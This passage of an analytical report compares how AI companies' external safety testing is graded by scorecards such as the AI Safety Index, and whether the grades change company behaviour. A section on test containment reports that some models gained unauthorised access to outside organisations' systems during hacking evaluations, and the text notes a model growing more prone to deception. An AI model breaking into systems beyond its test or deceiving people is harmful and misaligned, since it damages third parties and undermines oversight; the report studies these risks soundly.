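- The Institute praised Meta because its bug bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors". According to the grading sheet, Meta restricts its programme to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data.
- The section of the survey on external testing lists models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It asks about each company's most capable public model, so companies could reasonably answer about newer ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind named theirs. Meta did not name a model in its answers on external testing, and the Institute treated them as being about Muse Spark.
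- Google DeepMind's comment about the changes to Gemini also appears in OpenAI's column, where it makes no sense. The grading sheet records that OpenAI released the same version it had tested.
- The methodology summary refers to eight companies and then names nine.

None of these errors shows that a grade was wrong. The panel worked from the grading sheets, which correctly record Meta's answer on timing and the limits of its bug bounty. But most readers and most journalists will read the summary rather than the roughly one hundred pages of evidence.

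News outlets can add their own mistakes. NDTV swapped the ranks of two companies, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Earlier in the same article, it had correctly put DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh.

The Institute invites readers to send suggestions and promises to keep documenting its sources and assumptions. It deserves credit for publishing the sheets and survey answers, because outsiders could not have found these errors without them. A public list of corrections would take little effort and would help readers compare one edition with the next.

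### Whether the tests are safely contained

None of the scorecards grades whether external tests are safe to run. An evaluator testing how well a model can hack may give it hacking tools, switch off its filters and let it work unattended for hours. If the test environment is connected to the internet, the model may attack a real organisation instead of the practice target.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations while it improved its security.

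The panel could not have considered these incidents. Some of Anthropic's dated back to April, before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July. A grader who relies on public documents and voluntary answers will usually learn about such a failure only when the company decides to report it.

Even if the incidents had been disclosed earlier, they would not have clearly fit any of the indicators for external testing. The security and privacy line on the Institute's sheet covers whether the company keeps evaluators' prompts. The sheet's indicator on major safety incidents, in the Current Harms domain, covers harm that has already happened and how the company responded. SaferAI scores containment, but uses the word to mean security that protects a model from theft or misuse. Stein-Perlman's categories included preparing for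 extreme security, which is also mainly about protecting the model.

This gap matters more as companies follow the graders' advice. A company can improve its marks by giving outside testers a helpful-only model, higher usage limits and more time, but each of these increases the damage a badly contained test could do. Graders could ask whether the test environment is cut off from outside networks, who watches the model while it runs, and how quickly someone can stop it. Withholding access would be a poor solution, because the dangers that evaluators look for exist whether or not anyone tests for them.

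The Institute's survey also has no question about what happened after the tests. A company could give eight evaluators five weeks with a helpful-only model, receive an alarming report from one of them and launch on schedule. Its answers to all seven questions would be the same as if it had delayed the launch to fix the problem.

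## Has external testing become more alike across companies?

When Stein-Perlman complained about the lack of external testing in May 2024, he could find hardly any company that gave outsiders early access. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta now all name outside organisations that tested their flagship models before release, but the other companies in the AI Safety Index either report no such testing or have stopped reporting it.

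Companies can become more alike in whether they use external evaluators, how much access they give them, or how independent those evaluators are. They can become more alike in one of these ways without doing so in the others.

This comparison starts in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute first graded DeepSeek. The same seven companies have appeared in every edition since.

### Which companies use outside testers

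The table combines the Future of Life Institute's entries on external testing from July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. "None reported" means the Institute found no account of external testing, which does not prove that there was none.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK institute, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: UK institute |
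| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini: US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | GPT-5: the same five, plus SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI and Microsoft | GPT-5.5: US and UK institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview): testers not named | Gemini 2.5 Pro: testers not named | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
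| Meta | Llama 4: none reported | Llama 4: none reported | Muse Spark: Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
| xAI | Grok 3: none reported | Grok 4: testers not named | Grok 4.1: none reported |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None reported | GLM-4.6: China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | GLM-5: company says it commissioned none |
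| DeepSeek | R1: none reported | R1: none reported | V4: none reported |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the Index | Qwen3-Max: none reported | Qwen 3.5 Max: none reported |
| Mistral | Not in the Index | Not in the Index | Mistral Large 3: none reported |

Among the seven companies in all three editions, the number reporting external tests rose from three to five and then fell to four. The number naming their testers rose from two to three to four.

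Meta's change looks the most substantial. It reported no outside testing of Llama 4, then named eight organisations that worked on Muse Spark. That count somewhat overstates the outside testing, because Meta owns almost half of Scale AI, one of the eight, and four others did biosecurity work that included designing tests and modelling threats. But Apollo Research looked for deception and Irregular tested hacking, which is the kind of work external evaluators do for OpenAI.

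Google DeepMind's use of outside testers may have changed less than the table suggests. In July 2025 its model card had about half a page on outside tests and did not name the testers, but the company had described several weeks of outside testing in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It now names three organisations, which makes it look more like OpenAI, though much of that change could be in what it discloses rather than in its testing.

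Anthropic, by contrast, went from three named organisations to two and then one, possibly for good reason. It judged Claude Opus 4.7 to be less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't call for outside evaluators if a company has already shown a model to be comparably safe. Anthropic may therefore have saved its evaluators' time for Mythos, but the Institute's entry covers only Opus 4.7.

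Companies increasingly use the same evaluators. In July 2026 the entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all included Apollo Research, and those for OpenAI and Meta also included Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and SecureBio. This could make results easier to compare across companies. It also means that a danger Apollo Research doesn't know how to look for could go unnoticed at three companies, and that evaluators may run short of staff, as METR did with GPT-5.5.

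### How much access testers get

The next table gives the deepest access and the longest continuous testing period that each company reported for any evaluator. It leaves out the three companies that reported no external testing in any edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model; two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model; two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base model; two to three weeks |
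| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Filters off; three to five weeks | Filters off; two to three weeks |
| Anthropic | Early version of the model; depth and time not disclosed | Early version of the model; depth and time not disclosed | Pre-release versions with their full written reasoning; time not disclosed |
| Meta | No testing reported | No testing reported | Helpful-only or base model; time not disclosed |
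| xAI | No testing reported | Helpful-only or base model; more than five weeks | No testing reported |
| Z.ai | No testing reported | Helpful-only model; time not disclosed | No testing commissioned |

The companies that answer these questions now give testers similar access. They offer a model with its filters off or its refusal training removed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind give testers two to three weeks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let testers use the model more heavily than the public can, but still cap that use.

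The companies have converged at a fairly low level. In the three editions, no company reported letting an evaluator fine-tune its model or look at the activations, so all have stayed within the black-box access that Charnock and colleagues put at the bottom of their scale. OpenAI's answers on depth and time did not change in a year, although its models became much more capable.

Testing time may even have become shorter. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could have met the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues take from the EU's Code. The two to three weeks it reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of that and moved it closer to OpenAI's figure. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a smaller update, and Google DeepMind didn't regard it as a new flagship under its safety framework. The company might allow more time for its next major release.

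Anthropic is hard to compare with other companies because it left the survey questions on access and time blank. Charnock and colleagues found that its evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less time than OpenAI and Google DeepMind report giving. But Anthropic has been generous with information in at least one case. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the American and British government institutes would receive a minimally redacted copy of Anthropic's internal capabilities report. Such a report lets evaluators see where the company's own tests were limited.

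xAI reported the most generous terms for outside testers. It told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that evaluators had used a helpful-only or base version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks and had finished before the model was broadly used inside the company. But xAI didn't name the evaluators, so nobody could check this with them, and the Institute still advised xAI to allow more testing before release.

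### How independent the testers are

Companies disclose much less about independence. The table shows what each one reported about payment, publication and timing. A dash means the Institute's entry has no answer.

| Company and edition | Payment | Publishing what testers found before release | External tests and broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Paid some private consultants | Needs OpenAI's approval | – |
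| OpenAI, December 2025 | – | Needs OpenAI's approval | Tests finished after |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Offers to pay all testers | Needs OpenAI's approval | Tests finished after |
| Google DeepMind, July 2025 | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Pays testers | Restricted | – |
| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Pays testers | Company publishes its own summary | – |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | – | Apollo Research worded a one-page summary for the system card | – |
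| Anthropic, December 2025 | – | Allowed after company review | – |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | – | Allowed after company review | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | – | Allowed after company review | Tests finished before |
| Z.ai, December 2025 | – | Allowed without approval once the model is out | Tests for scheming, situational awareness and hacking finished before |
| Meta, July 2026 | – | – | Tests finished before |

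The closest thing to a common practice is for the company to review pre-release findings and have the power to remove material. Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and xAI said it did. Google DeepMind has been more restrictive, since it writes the published summary itself. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute named Z.ai as the only company that let evaluators publish without censorship, but Z.ai reported no external testing of its next model.

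Payment seems to have become more common, because OpenAI went from paying "some" consultants to offering payment to every outside tester. OpenAI may have changed its policy or may only have given a fuller answer, since the Institute added its question about ties in 2026. Companies have not converged on timing, as Meta and OpenAI report opposite practices.

The Institute also changed what it counts. In July 2025 its definition of external testing covered "solely" evaluators unaffiliated with the company and excluded collaborative arrangements. By December it counted all external assessments and asked reviewers to judge how independent they were. OpenAI's December list included the red team of Microsoft, a major shareholder. Some of the growth in the lists of testers may therefore come from the broader definition.

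### Whether the grades have moved closer together

The table gives each company's Risk Assessment grade, which covers external testing and five other practices, followed by its overall score.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | B (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | B (2.31) | C+ (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C+ (2.08) | C+ (2.01) |
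| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | F (1.23) | D (1.17) | D- (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D+ (1.12) | F (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D (0.98) | F (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

The top three companies now all have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but whether their grades rose or fell to reach it depends on the starting date. In July 2025, Anthropic had a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had lower grades. By December, Google DeepMind had risen to a C+, while Anthropic and OpenAI had higher grades that have since fallen.

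The December comparison is fairer because the Institute rewrote the grading scale after July 2025. On the old scale, a company earned a C if its testing gave "moderate confidence with concerning gaps", and the scale did not mention outside review. The new scale includes outside review at every grade from A to D, so a C+ in July 2025 does not mean the same thing as a C+ in July 2026.

Companies with the same letter grade can also have different scores. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so the top three could still be almost 0.4 points apart in Risk Assessment. In December, when the Institute published the scores behind the letters, Anthropic had 3.18 and Google DeepMind 2.68, a gap of 0.5.

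The gap between the first- and third-place overall scores, the simplest measure of their spread, fell from 0.88 (2.64 - 1.76) in July 2025 to 0.65 (2.66 - 2.01) in July 2026.

That leaves out everyone below the top three. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, covers all seven companies. To calculate it for July 2026:

- The seven scores add up to 10.27, so the average is 1.467.
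- The squared distances from that average add up to 4.407.
- Dividing by seven gives 0.630, and the square root of that is 0.79.

The same calculation for July 2025 gives 0.75. So the leaders moved closer together while the group as a whole spread out slightly.

| Measure of spread | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and third | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation, seven companies | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
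| Standard deviation without xAI | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Average of the top three minus average of the other four | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.49 |

I think the rise in the standard deviation from 0.75 to 0.79 is weak evidence that external testing has become less alike across companies, because xAI alone accounts for it. Without xAI, the standard deviation falls from 0.81 to 0.78.

The grading has changed too much for such small differences to mean anything. The Institute used 33 indicators in July 2025, 35 in December and 37 in July 2026. The panel grew from six reviewers to eight, then shrank to seven, and only four people served on all three panels. The models also changed.

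A company's grade can change for reasons other than external testing. DeepSeek's Risk Assessment grade went from F to D and back to F, although its entry on external testing was empty each time. The spread of scores was narrower in the December edition mostly because the lower-scoring companies did better.

The gap between first and third place shrank by more, 0.23 points. This matches the record of practices at least loosely, since Google DeepMind disclosed much more about its testers over the year. But all of the narrowing had happened by December, and the gap has widened a little since.

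In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute warned that the gap between companies was widening because a few motivated firms were adopting stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. Five months later it wrote that recent steps by some of the lower-scoring companies could help close the gap by the next edition. Meta then improved its score, but the other four companies in that group scored lower than before.

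### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta gave the panel much more to grade. It had published about one page on tests for the most serious dangers with Llama 4, while the Future of Life Institute cites more than 50 pages for Muse Spark, covering biology and chemistry, hacking, and loss of control. Meta reported that without safeguards Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" level for biological and chemical weapons, and that safeguards brought the risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta also answered the Institute's survey, which it had not done for the December edition.

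Between December and July, Meta's grades rose in four of the six domains and fell in Current Harms, and its overall score rose by only 0.22 points. It moved from sixth place to fourth because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just above it, both dropped. Meta would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its December score of 1.10.

xAI's story is almost the reverse. It did not answer the 2026 survey, and the survey had been the only source for its account of five weeks of external testing. Once that was gone, the panel had only a short system card for Grok 4.1, which did not specify any outside testers. xAI may have stopped using them or may just have stopped talking about them.

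One reviewer on the panel also found "gaping holes" in xAI's own tests, including a lack of data on whether the model could carry out AI research. xAI's results showed that Grok 4.1 was more prone to deception and manipulation than its predecessor.

However, external testing explains little of xAI's longer decline. Between July 2025 and July 2026, its Risk Assessment grade rose from F to D-, partly because it started from a low base, having published no relevant model card for Grok 3. Its overall score fell because of other domains. Governance and Accountability dropped from C- to F, Information Sharing from C+ to D, and Current Harms from D+ to F. The F in Current Harms dates from December 2025, when xAI did exceptionally badly on a benchmark of how often models refuse harmful requests. The panel gave it another F in July 2026 and criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to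 make sexualised images of others, including minors.

### The companies that report no external testing

In July 2026, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all got an F for Risk Assessment. None of them reported any external testing of its current model, but the reasons may differ.

Z.ai did answer the question. For its previous model, it named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a Chinese government ministry and had tested for "general safety issues". For GLM-5, it said it had commissioned no independent organisation to test for dangerous capabilities. Z.ai may have stopped external testing, or it may have decided that general safety tests by a government body did not fit the question. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from D+ to F.

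The Future of Life Institute cautions that Chinese and American companies are hard to compare fairly. American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often prepare for draft laws and government standards that have not yet come into force. The Institute says it is unclear which of these a company is more likely to honour.

The difference matters because Chinese rules require security assessments before a company offers some AI services to the public. A company could go through an official assessment and have nothing to put in a system card. If so, "none reported" would understate the outside scrutiny its model had received.

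But those assessments are probably not a substitute for the tests in this comparison. According to the Institute, no binding national rule or national standard in China explicitly addresses the most serious risks from advanced AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but requires tests only for hacking. A Shenzhen regulation calls for high-risk applications to be assessed in advance, but it doesn't apply to the models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which are based elsewhere.

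Mistral's silence about external testing is harder to explain by a different regulatory culture, because the company is French and the EU's Code calls for independent external evaluators for the models it covers.

### Developments since June 2026

The Institute's record does not cover Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These models could change the findings in either direction, because stronger models give companies more reason to bring in outside testers but also make the tests more dangerous. Anthropic has halted external cyber evaluations once for that reason. If other companies do the same, their practices could become more alike because outsiders are testing less.

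## Have the grades changed what AI companies do?

Within a year of getting a D for risk assessment, Meta went from reporting no outside tests to naming eight outside organisations. xAI started with an F, reported some outside tests and then stopped reporting them. Neither case shows whether the grade had any effect, because companies change their practices for many other reasons.

To credit a grade with a change, we need a specific recommendation, a matching change made after the company received it, and no better explanation. It also helps to check companies that got the same advice and did nothing, because some changes would match the recommendations even if the grades had no effect.

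### What companies did with a year of advice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gives 19 pieces of advice to individual companies and one to all seven. The Institute said the individual advice could raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". The table compares the advice that is easiest to check with what the companies had done by July 2026.

| Advice in July 2025 | Companies | Position in July 2026 |
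|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published a partial one; the others had not published theirs |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had |
| Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta had published much more; xAI had published some results, with large gaps; the panel found little to assess at the other two |
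| Disclose more about outside evaluations and invest more in them | Google DeepMind | It disclosed more; whether it invested more is unclear |
| Coordinate the safety team with Google's policy team | Google DeepMind | Reviewers still found that Google's lobbying did not match its AI chief's public statements |
| Publish a first plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans | All seven | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three strongest companies |

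The first five rows cover 12 pieces of advice to individual companies. Meta clearly followed one, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each partly followed one. After a year, companies had not followed the other eight, a poor result for advice the Institute considered fairly easy to follow.

The other seven are harder to judge. For example, the Institute told OpenAI to rebuild its safety teams, but outsiders can't easily see how much capacity those teams have.

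### Answering the survey

The clearest response to the Index is that more companies now answer its survey. The July 2025 row comes from the Future of Life Institute's list of replies.

| Edition | Replies | Companies that replied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 of 7 (43%) | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8 (63%) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9 (56%) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

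The number of companies replying grew only between July and December 2025, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to reply. Three of the five companies that took part in December had also replied in July, although Cumming's announcement of the December edition says that five companies took part "for the first time".

Of the things the Institute has asked companies to do, replying to its survey is the one its grades most likely influenced. The Institute grades companies on whether they reply, and no law requires them to. After one edition publicly listed Anthropic and Google DeepMind as not having replied, both replied to the next survey. They may also have been copying OpenAI, or the Institute's staff may have asked more persistently. Both would still be effects of running a scorecard, even if they aren't effects of the grade.

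The survey has also made some details of outside testing public, but companies can reply with little effort and without saying much. When asked to name its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic wrote "Please see our system cards" and added links instead of listing the names.

Besides making his claim about internal discussions, Tegmark told Axios that companies' growing interest in replying "shows that they care". Companies that reply presumably care how they look. To show that the survey affects their decisions, someone inside a company would have to describe a meeting where it came up and what the company did differently afterwards. A dated memo would be better evidence, because people may later credit the Index for something they had already decided.

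xAI's departure may even be a case of grading backfiring. It was in fourth place in December 2025, with a D overall, and then failed to reply for the first time since the Index began. The company may have concluded that replying did not help its grade. It may also have had nobody to write the answers, since the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its grade for information sharing fell from C to D.

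### Anthropic's whistleblowing policy

The most promising case outside the survey is about whistleblowing rather than testing. The Future of Life Institute told four companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic published its policy within five months. But AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, was also pressing for this, and California was passing a law on the subject.

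- **October 2024:** OpenAI publishes its policy, after a row over staff agreements that appeared to require permission before employees could raise concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied that they did.
- **July 2025:** The Institute gives its advice. In the same month, AIWI begins a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with more than 35 signatories.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers. Anthropic had supported the bill.
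- **November 2025:** The Institute publishes Anthropic's survey reply, in which the company says that it expects to share more about its policy "in the near future".
- **2 December 2025:** The next edition of the Index appears.
- **18 December 2025:** AIWI reports that Anthropic has published a policy.

The December grades can't have prompted the decision, because Anthropic had already told the Institute about its plan. The July advice came early enough to have prompted it, but so did the campaign and the law.

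The campaign's influence is hard to separate from the Index's. AIWI's appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cites the Index as evidence that companies keep their policies private. AIWI also supports the Institute's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies. If AIWI persuaded Anthropic, the Index may have helped by providing evidence for the campaign.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, which first reported that the policy was coming, describes AIWI's lobbying and Anthropic's support for SB 53 but does not mention the Index. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed Anthropic's decision to act without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. His comment may understate the law's influence. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, which gave Anthropic reason to put its reporting channels in order that winter, even if no regulator was making it publish them.

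Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy also falls short of the Institute's request. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework or, if they concern that executive, to the company's president.

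Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got the same advice in the same month and faced the same campaign, but by July 2026 none had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed only parts of their arrangements, through the survey or in related documents. One AI company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Since the same advice and campaign did not get these three companies to publish, Anthropic may have been more willing to do so in the first place.

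OpenAI has since updated its whistleblower policy. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew noted that the update followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other companies. This looks like the start of companies competing to improve their policies, but Drew also points to whistleblower protections in the EU's AI Act and SB 53. The group behind the Index was one of several asking Anthropic to publish its policy. The Index probably helped a little, though nothing on record shows that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the policy private.

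### Advice on external testing

The Institute has given less advice about external testing, and the results are weaker.

| Advice | What followed | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Google DeepMind: disclose more about outside evaluations and invest more in them | It described its testing in the next survey and later named three testers, but its longest testing period got shorter | New disclosure rules |
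| July 2025, Meta: do more risk assessment and publish the results | It published far more about Muse Spark than about Llama 4, and named eight outside organisations | New leadership, a more dangerous model, new disclosure rules |
| December 2025, xAI: allow more testing before release | It reported no outside tests of Grok 4.1, but had released that model before the advice appeared | – |
| December 2025, Google DeepMind: stop hand-picking and paying evaluators | It still pays them | – |
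| July 2026, OpenAI: assess the risks of internal use before it begins | Too early to judge | – |
| July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta: arrange independent audits | Too early to judge | Illinois's audit law, the White House accord |

Google DeepMind followed the disclosure part of the July 2025 advice. It did not follow the December advice to stop paying evaluators, but it had little time to do so. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within months, and the company may already have hired testers for it.

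Meta made the largest change, and the advice could have contributed. But Meta did not answer the survey in either 2025 edition, so there is little sign that it was paying attention to the Index at the time. It had also put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work in June 2025, and the 2026 panel noticed a change in its attitude to AI risks after the reshuffle. Meta also judged Muse Spark a high biological and chemical risk without safeguards, which is a good reason to bring in biosecurity experts whatever its grade the year before.

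The leading companies were using outside testers before the Index existed. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in 2023, and outside groups used Gemini 1.5 Pro before its release in 2024. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American government's AI institute test their models before release. The first edition of the Index came out about three months later, so its grades can't have started these arrangements, though they might have helped to keep them going.

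### Promises to pause

Four companies weakened their promises to pause, which troubled the 2026 panel more than anything else. If grades had much influence, we would expect companies to be most careful with the promises that graders care about most. Yet two of the four got a better grade for their safety frameworks than in December.

| Company | Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
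|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

The panel might have graded Anthropic and Meta higher still if they had kept their promises. One of the panel's members had also changed. Both companies had made real additions, too. Meta's framework described in more detail how it identifies risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has a section on external review, covering how to choose reviewers and what access to give them.

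The document in which Anthropic backed away from pausing development on its own also set rules for outside checks. According to its website, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and independent outsiders may review them. These reviews could be useful, because all nine companies' entries for independent review in the 2026 Index are blank. But they are a much smaller burden on Anthropic than stopping development while its rivals continued.

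The new policy also includes a public list of safety goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic promises updates on whether it meets them and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic is relying on its reputation to keep it to these goals, much as the Institute relies on reputation to make grades work. Its experience with the pause promise is not encouraging, because its overall score barely moved after it publicly gave up that well-known commitment.

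Tegmark does not blame the people at these companies. He told Krishan that they feel trapped, because a company that stopped would "get their lunch eaten by their competitors". If he is right, the promise to pause would have been dropped even with a harsher grade, because losing the market matters more to a company than losing a few tenths of a point.

### Laws and pledges as other explanations

Several laws and pledges cover the same practices as the Index. Some came early enough to explain changes in the July 2026 edition, for which the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

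| Possible cause | Timing | Could it explain changes up to June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 | Yes, for tests by government institutes |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Yes. It calls for independent outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Yes, for published frameworks and summaries of outside evaluators' role |
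| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Only if companies prepared early |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Only if companies prepared early |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators | September 2026 | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No |

The law is the most likely cause of the improvements in safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute itself wrote that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering testing, safeguards and security, which it describes as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other rules. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it removed the promise to pause unilaterally, its "voluntary safety policy".

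This is a specific change that the company itself explains, which is the kind of evidence the case for grades lacks. It doesn't prove that the law would have preserved that promise, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to pause.

Anthropic's website also lists the outside commitments that each of its safety practices helps meet. For its use of external evaluators, it lists a G7 code of conduct, two sets of commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and a technology industry alliance. The Index is not on that list, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, because the page lists commitments rather than grades.

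The two September 2026 entries in the table came too late to affect the July edition, but they will make the next one harder to interpret. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents are a more obvious reason for the pledges than the companies' July grades of C+ and C.

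The White House accord provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. xAI signed it along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, a few months after leaving the Institute's survey unanswered. Signing does not mean xAI has been audited, but it suggests that a president can get a company to sign an accord even after it has stopped replying to its graders.

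Grades might still matter indirectly if legislators used them to justify these laws. A bill's findings, a committee report or a hearing transcript that cited the Index would be good evidence. The Institute's involvement in lawmaking would not be enough, because it has other ways to influence legislators. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI rules called Protect What's Human, and one of the Index's reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that advocates regulation. A law that followed their lobbying might have passed without the grades.

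### How a study could separate the causes

The Institute could test its own influence by deciding at random which advice to publish. For each edition, the panel could write eight recommendations for every company and sort them into four pairs of about equal difficulty. It would toss a coin for each pair, publish one recommendation and leave the other sealed with a third party for a year. Then someone who did not know which recommendations had been published would check which ones the company had followed.

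New laws, accidents and changes of leadership would affect the published and sealed recommendations in each pair about equally. If companies followed 30% of the published recommendations and 10% of the sealed ones, publication would account for the 20-percentage-point difference.

The study would need about 62 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Nine companies with four pairs each would provide 36 per edition, or 72 over two editions. Recommendations to the same company aren't fully independent, so three or four editions would be safer.

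The Institute could also send some recommendations privately. If companies followed private advice as often as published advice, they would mainly be learning from the graders. If they followed it less often, publicity would be part of the reason they follow published advice.

Withholding safety advice for a year is a problem, and the panel could not withhold anything urgent. Companies could also guess some of the sealed advice from the published list of indicators, which would make the two groups look more alike and hide part of the effect.

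The measurements should come from evaluators where possible, because a study based on system cards would count a fuller description as better testing. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio could each confidentially record how many days they had with a model, what access they got and whether the company changed what they wrote.

This experiment would measure the effect of published advice, but not of the letter grade. To measure the grade's effect, the Institute could use its plan to cover more companies. SaferAI has scored the frameworks of Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, none of which is in the Index. The Institute could randomly choose which of them to grade first, then compare the testing of graded and ungraded companies a year later. With so few companies, only a very large effect would be detectable.

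## What public ratings have done in other industries

Restaurants, hospitals and large industrial firms have had public grades for decades. Researchers have compared graded organizations with similar ungraded ones, but no such study exists for AI scorecards. The results from other industries are mixed, and part of the best-known success story turned out to be wrong.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

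In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades, based on health inspections, for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that restaurants' inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. They estimated that these hospital admissions fell by about 20%, by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999.

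A bad grade cost a restaurant money. According to the Transparency Policy Project, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began in 1998 to 83% in 2003. Before the programme, inspectors could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60. Posting grades in the window gave restaurants a reason to score higher.

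Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including Seattle and South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the fall in food poisoning. Nobody re-examined that finding for almost 15 years. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital records going back to 1983 and the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law.

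They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella cases fell just as sharply:

| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
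|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
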